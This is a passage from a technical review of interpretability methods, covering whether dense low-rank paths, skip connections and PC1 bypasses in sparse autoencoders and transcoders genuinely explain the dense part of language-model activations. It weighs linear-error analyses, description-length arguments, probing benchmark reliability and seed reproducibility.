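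### Later work on skip transcoders

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, a related paper from the same group, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained a skip transcoder on one MLP of Pythia-160M and had a language model estimate the latents' values from their descriptions. Using these estimates raised the loss about as much as setting the MLP's output to zero, so the descriptions are still far from replacing the latents.

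The descriptions failed mainly because they fit too many passages. They wrongly predicted activity in about 20% of the cases in which a latent was silent. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active on each token, so this error rate would wrongly activate about 6,500 latents per token. The problem is easy to miss in a test with equal numbers of active and silent cases. Paulo and Belrose postponed any analysis of the skip connection.

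If the skip connection absorbed dense structure, skip transcoders should have fewer dense latents. Paulo and colleagues found no significant difference in density between their skip transcoders and SAEs. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) examined a skip transcoder on one layer of SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, and found no latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They didn't compare it with a transcoder without the skip connection, so the lack of dense latents may be due to the layer rather than the skip connection.

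Quirke and colleagues also trained skip transcoders whose latents could only be 0 or 1. Some of these latents fired on more than half of all tokens and were not interpretable. The team suspects that these frequent latents carried information normally stored in a latent's exact strength. The skip connection was available throughout, so it evidently couldn't represent this information, perhaps because the information depends nonlinearly on x.

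Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) provide the closest later evidence on the skip term in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They replaced an MLP in Gemma 3 4B with its own most active neurons, about 50 per token, followed by a trained linear correction of the output. This replacement had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU. Adding a learned skip connection from the layer's input lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence.

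In that setting, the linear term accounted for variance that did not affect the model's predictions, whereas in the experiments of Paulo and colleagues it clearly reduced the damage to predictions. These results may be compatible if the pruned neurons and the trained correction already supply the linear structure that later layers use, but a transcoder with 32 latents does not. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

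Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with the MLP's Jacobian, which describes how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. Across 13 public transcoders, many latents closely matched single neurons, and these latents made up more than half of all latent activity in late layers. They followed the Jacobian, while the other latents mostly didn't.

Comparing W_skip with the MLP's Jacobian averaged over many tokens could similarly show what W_skip represents. If the two are close, W_skip describes how the layer typically responds to its input. If they are far apart, it may be correcting errors in the sparse part. Paulo and colleagues proposed a related test, comparing the skip connection with a separately obtained linear approximation of the MLP. Training W_skip and b₂ with no latents would also help, because nobody has reported how much of the MLP's output the linear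 term can explain alone.

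## Whether the dense part is explained or only renamed

A dense component L of full rank can reconstruct every activation without the dictionary. FVU and splice cost are then both zero, even though the hybrid only copies its input. Limiting the rank reduces this copying, but each added dimension still lets L copy a little more of the activation, whether or not the network has a dense component.

Lower error alone doesn't show that a hybrid explains more, because the dense part, L, may only be reproducing what an SAE failed to reconstruct. It can do this only to the extent that a linear map can reproduce the SAE's error.

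### The linear part of SAE error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this directly. They took existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, computed the error x − Sae(x) on each token, and fitted the matrix M that best predicts the error from the activation:

x − Sae(x) = M x + n

They call M x the linear error and n the nonlinear error. M is an unrestricted matrix, 2,304 by 2,304 on Gemma 2 2B. They fit M on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from ordinary text and tested it on the rest. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This also removed the massive activation on the first token, so that token can't explain the results.

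M predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The share was smaller for wider dictionaries and larger sparsity budgets. SAEs return vectors that are slightly too short, by about 10% in Gemma Scope, but M does more than scale them back up. If it only did that, M x would point in nearly the same direction as x, whereas the actual cosine between them was about 0.5.

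The error's length was even easier to predict. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Large SAEs did badly on the same tokens as small ones, so a larger dictionary mostly shrinks the errors without moving them to other tokens.

In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance. In other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat too. Engels and colleagues extrapolated the middle-layer trends and found that the total error levels off above the nonlinear error. If the trends hold, some linear error would remain however wide the dictionary became.

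They interpreted the shrinking part as features that the smaller SAEs hadn't yet learned, and suspected that the nonlinear part is different in kind. To check, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance in that error unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about five points lower on automated interpretability. Choosing the active latents with a stronger search algorithm cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

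Both parts of the error matter to the model. The team added each one back to the SAE's reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction disappeared. Each part removed a share roughly proportional to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. The linear error is therefore not especially important for its size, which falls short of supporting the claim that activations contain a small dense component on which the model heavily depends.

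### What the linear fit can identify

A short derivation shows why a predictable error isn't yet evidence of a dense component in the network. The best linear prediction of a difference is the difference of the best linear predictions. The best prediction of x from x is x itself. Writing B x for the best linear prediction of Sae(x), and leaving out constants, we get

M x = x − B x

n = B x − Sae(x)

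The nonlinear error is therefore the negative of the part of the SAE's output that isn't a linear function of the activation. It is zero for a perfect SAE, but also for an SAE that returns the same vector for every token, since M then copies the whole activation. Engels and colleagues found that Sae(x) predicts half of the variance in the nonlinear error, but they warn that this result may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of Sae(x).

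Suppose an activation takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often along a line, and the SAE has a latent for positive values but none for negative ones. It returns 0, 0 and 1, so its errors are −1, 0 and 0. A linear fit on the activation predicts 75% of the variance in these errors. The remainder, the nonlinear error, equals 8% of the variance in the activation. But both parts come from the missing latent, and adding it would remove them. How the two parts change as dictionaries grow is better evidence that they differ in kind than the split itself.

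Engels and colleagues suggested that SAE designers might add "low-rank dense side channels", and Deng and colleagues later built one. Whether 24 dimensions can hold much of the linear error depends on the rank M needs. Refitting M with its rank limited to 24, then 100, then 500, would show where the share of error it predicts stops rising. PC1 alone can't account for the linear error of the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, since almost none of their error lay along it.

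### Counting the bits

The copying hybrid can't get the best score under description length, which is the total number of bits needed to send someone the activations. That total is the sum of the bits for each token's code, the bits to correct the remaining error to some fixed precision, and the bits to send the decoder once. By this measure, a shorter total means a better explanation.

Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 latents, with 64 active on each token. If each coefficient's value takes 8 bits, sending a sparse coefficient takes 21.2 bits, because the receiver also needs log₂ 9,216 ≈ 13.2 bits to identify its latent. Sending a dense coefficient takes only 8 bits, because the same 24 directions apply to every token and need no index.

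| Code for one activation | Bits |
|---|---|
| All 2,304 coordinates | 18,432 |
| 64 latents | 1,355 |
| 64 latents and 24 dense coefficients | 1,547 |
| 55 latents and 24 dense coefficients | 1,356 |
| 40 latents and 24 dense coefficients | 1,039 |

The copying hybrid now uses nearly 14 times as many bits as the sparse code. The table also shows that there is no single fair comparison for a low-rank path. At matched sparsity, the hybrid uses 14% more bits than the SAE. If we match the number of coefficients instead, the hybrid has 40 latents and uses 23% fewer bits. The two use the same number of bits when the hybrid has about 55 latents.

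Extra coefficients can still save at least as many bits as they add by reducing the error. If the error is roughly Gaussian and spread evenly over n dimensions, lowering the FVU from F₁ to F₂ saves (n/2) log₂(F₁/F₂) bits per token. To save 192 bits per token on Gemma 2 2B, the dense path must lower an FVU of 0.200 to about 0.178.

The PC1 bypass needs only one extra coefficient. In Qwen-2.5-7B it lowered content FVU enough to save about 1,070 bits per token, many times more than the coefficient takes to encode. In Gemma 2 2B it saves about 16 bits. That is more than an 8-bit coefficient uses, but PC1 may need more than 8 bits, because 256 levels spread over a range of 1,000 are about 4 apart. In Gemma, the bypass therefore saves roughly as many bits as it adds.

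A better code, which gives frequent latents shorter indices, also narrows the gap in bits between sparse and dense coefficients. Consider an antipodal pair in which each latent fires on 45% of tokens and neither fires on the other 10%. Encoding which case applies takes 1.4 bits on average, and the value takes another 7.2, for a total of 8.6. A single signed coefficient of the same precision takes 9 bits, including one for the sign. Replacing the pair with a dense coefficient therefore saves nothing, although the pair would have taken 19 bits with fixed-length indices. Part of a hybrid's apparent savings in bits depends on how the indices are encoded.

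A short code can also fail to be an interpretation. Rotating the axes of the 24 dense coefficients doesn't change the code length, so the score doesn't distinguish meaningful axes from arbitrary ones. Identifying what a coefficient represents hardly changes the score either. If position in the sentence predicted 75% of a coefficient's variance, the receiver could infer much of its value from the text, but its code would shorten only from eight bits to seven, even though most people would consider finding that relationship a large step towards understanding the coefficient.

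Description length also has a limiting case, in which a receiver who has the text and the language model needs no bits at all because the model computes every activation from the text. The score is useful only if a person can understand the decoder, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

### Four tests

Reconstruction and code length don't show whether a hybrid explains the dense part or only renames it. It seems reasonable to also test whether the hybrid outperforms the alternatives at an equal budget, whether its dictionary is better in ways beyond having fewer bad latents, whether someone can name the variables in the dense part, and whether those names lead to correct predictions about interventions.

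The budget test rules out gains that any extra coefficients would bring. The dictionary test is needed because a hybrid can look better just by removing latents that researchers could have ignored. Suppose a probe uses the single latent whose average value differs most between two classes. A dense latent averages 20 in one class and 18 in the other, with a spread of 10. A sparse latent has the value 3 on half of the first class and never fires on the second, so its averages are 1.5 and 0. The probe picks the dense latent because its averages differ by 2 rather than 1.5. It then classifies 54% of examples correctly, when the sparse latent would have given 75%. If a hybrid removes the dense latent, the probe picks the sparse one and accuracy rises by 21 points. Excluding dense latents from the probe would give the same gain with the original dictionary.

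Absorption is a more demanding check on the dictionary, because it concerns the ordinary latents. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used suite of SAE tests, attributes absorption to the pressure for sparsity, so a hybrid that frees up room in the sparsity budget might reduce it only by easing that pressure. The comparison would again have to use an equal total budget for the sparse and dense parts combined.

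Naming a variable means stating what a dense coefficient measures in terms other than the activation itself. The intervention test then requires predicting the effect of an intervention before running it. Showing that deleting a direction damages the model isn't enough, since a model can depend heavily on a direction nobody understands.

The table applies the tests to the main hybrids. A dash means there is no result to judge by.

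| Method | Equal budget | Better dictionary | Named variable | Predicted intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 bypass | Large gain in Qwen, small elsewhere | Mainly in Qwen | First token in GPT-2 and Llama | Correct in GPT-2 and Llama |
| Rank-24 path | Gains at matched sparsity | Better probing, fewer dense latents | None for single coefficients | Damage from removal only |
| Token lookup | Fewer latents, many more weights | More complex latents in a small sample | The current token | – |
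| Temporal Feature Analysis | Same error, many more weights | Lower scores in a rival's test | Earlier context, in general terms | Worked for four of nine words |
| Skip connection | Lower loss, with a full-rank map | One to four points, on one model | None | – |

The evidence is most complete for the PC1 bypass. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing each token's PC1 coefficient with the average for its position did almost no harm, as expected if later layers use PC1 only to tell the first token from the rest. In Qwen, positional averages undid only about two thirds of the damage done by a single overall average, so about a third of PC1's effect on the model's predictions remains unexplained.

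This procedure would work for any dense component. One replaces its coefficients with the values that the proposed explanation predicts and measures how much of the loss is recovered. This measures how much of the dense part is explained, which splice cost can't do because a hybrid restores the dense part exactly.

The dictionary test is less favourable to the bypass, because ignoring the tiles in an ordinary SAE gave most of the same benefits for ranking latents. The remaining latents did reconstruct a little better with the bypass, since about 84% of GPT-2's reduction in content error came from ordinary tokens, not the ones with massive activations. But the reduction was small.

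An easy control for the rank-24 path would be to apply the same exclusion, dropping the dense latents from an ordinary SAE's probing candidates and measuring how much of the reported gain remains. An intervention test could build on the MMLU result, in which removing the absorbed part destroyed the classifier's ability to identify a question's topic. If the path stores the topic, copying the path's coefficients from a chemistry question into a law question should make the model continue as though the subject were chemistry.

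Token lookup does best on naming, and a receiver who has the text needs no bits to choose the row. Swapping the rows for "cat" and "dog" would test whether the table holds what the model uses to tell the two apart. The skip connection is at the other extreme: it clearly helped predictions, but as a full-rank map without an analysis, it is the dense component closest to the copying hybrid.

### The disagreement over sparse probing

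The main evidence that a dense path improves the dictionary comes from probing, and the results are mixed. Deng and colleagues report that the rank-24 path improved both sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Delisle and Tan found that the PC1 bypass changed average probing accuracy by less than one point in every model.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited these tests, mostly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer that Deng and colleagues used. For part of the audit, Chanin ran each test five times on one fixed SAE with different random seeds, so any difference in scores was noise. Chanin used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be trustworthy at the 95% level.

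| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

TPP performed worst. With 50 latents deleted, two scores would have to differ by almost the whole average score to be distinguishable. With 500 deleted, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, so the test would rank a barely trained SAE above a finished one. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. With ten latents deleted, an SAE's TPP score had almost no correlation with how well its atoms matched the true directions (−0.03). The TPP gain that Deng and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence for the low-rank path.

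Sparse probing was more reliable, and its scores on the artificial data mostly rose with the quality of the dictionary. But these thresholds cover only the noise in running the test, and training a second SAE with another seed adds more. When Chanin compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE across three training seeds, a different variant scored highest on one-latent probing for each seed. A gain from the low-rank path would need to be several points, or hold across several training runs, to be meaningful. Whitening's gain of about five points on one-latent probes is that large, so preprocessing can affect probing by more than the noise.

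The null result for the bypass isn't conclusive either. Delisle and Tan gave each probe 20 latents and averaged their values over up to 64 tokens. On Chanin's artificial data, probes with 16 latents scored above 0.99 for almost every SAE when the target was a single feature, even though the SAEs matched the true directions to very different degrees (0.56 to 0.79). A probe with that many latents can often compensate for a poor latent. A test with one to five latents would be more sensitive, and the bypass might do better on it.

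The two methods also remove different things. In Gemma 2 2B, the top-ranked latents were already reproducible without the bypass, so removing PC1 could improve little. A rank-24 path can replace many dense latents that are unrelated to PC1. Both results could therefore be correct if the other 23 dimensions produce a real gain. But the gain could equally come from the 24 uncounted coefficients, from the removal of dense latents that the probe would otherwise select, or from noise. Running both methods on the 113-dataset version, with several seeds and the same total number of coefficients, would largely distinguish these explanations.

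Even a clear gain in probing would have limited meaning. In an online exchange about SAE probing, Sam Marks argued that such experiments don't test whether SAEs represent concepts crisply or decompose activations completely. He expected that even if an SAE broke activations into human-understandable latents with nothing missing, sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones. If he is right, a hybrid could separate the dense part correctly and still not improve probing.

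### Subspaces that recur across seeds

Sun and colleagues found that the subspace spanned by dense latents recurs across training seeds although the individual latents don't, which is one reason to model that subspace as a unit. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among latents that are not dense, so reproducibility may be weaker evidence about the dense part than it first appears.

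One study trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights. About 52% of the latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, less than half the rate of the stable ones, and many responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. But the unstable latents from different runs spanned closely matching subspaces.

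Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with artificial activations built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 80 spread over the whole space and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. The 20 features in the plane were sparse, but their directions recurred only about a quarter of the time, because the SAEs learned a different set of atoms to cover the plane in each run.

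A recurring subspace with changing latents therefore doesn't show that the subspace's content is dense. The subspace may hold many rare features crowded into few dimensions, a possibility that Sun and colleagues' retraining experiment also left open. Moving such a subspace into an always-on path would hide those features. In GPT-2, the path would also have to be very large, because the unstable latents had an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 dimensions.

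This ambiguity may also explain why the PC1 bypass barely changed reproducibility across the whole dictionary. Removing one direction can't determine which atoms an SAE should choose within the hundreds of other directions.

The two groups seem to disagree about which latents matter. Gerasimov and colleagues found that masking stable latents did far more damage than masking four times as many unstable ones, while Delisle and Tan found that the 50 most important latents in GPT-2 were among the least reproducible. The results probably differ because Gerasimov and colleagues masked random samples of stable and unstable latents, whereas Delisle and Tan looked at the very top of the importance ranking, where the tiles are. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan found that importance rises slightly with reproducibility, with a rank correlation between 0.11 and 0.19.

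### The case for each answer

The argument that hybrids only rename the residue starts with the low-rank path, whose 24 coefficients have no natural axes. The number of dense latents falls because the path now carries their signal. On this view, the ablations by Deng and colleagues strengthen the objection, because the more damage removing the path does, the more the model's behaviour depends on unlabelled numbers. Before the change, an interpreter could study individual dense latents, and Sun and colleagues identified functions for some of them. Afterwards, the dictionary looks cleaner and scores better, but the tests leave out the least understood part of the activation. The derivation about linear error adds to the suspicion, since a linear map will always absorb whatever an SAE does badly, for any reason.

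The best evidence that separation explains something comes from Qwen and GPT-2. In Qwen, one coefficient replaced dozens of latents and cut the content error by a third at the same total budget. In GPT-2 and Llama, separation replaced a set of irreproducible latents that seemed vital with one variable that has a known function, which an intervention confirmed. Neither result depends on a benchmark of doubtful reliability. Separation also showed the researchers where to look, because nobody could have found the role of PC1 by reading latents that change with every training run.

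The disagreement is partly about whether a subspace can count as explained when its individual coordinates can't. It sometimes can, as when two coefficients together give a city's location on a map. Rotating the axes would change both numbers, but we would still know what the pair represents and could predict the effect of moving the point. The dense components beyond PC1 would need a similar explanation of their whole subspace, and that explanation would then have to pass the replacement test, which position passed in GPT-2 but only partly passed in Qwen.
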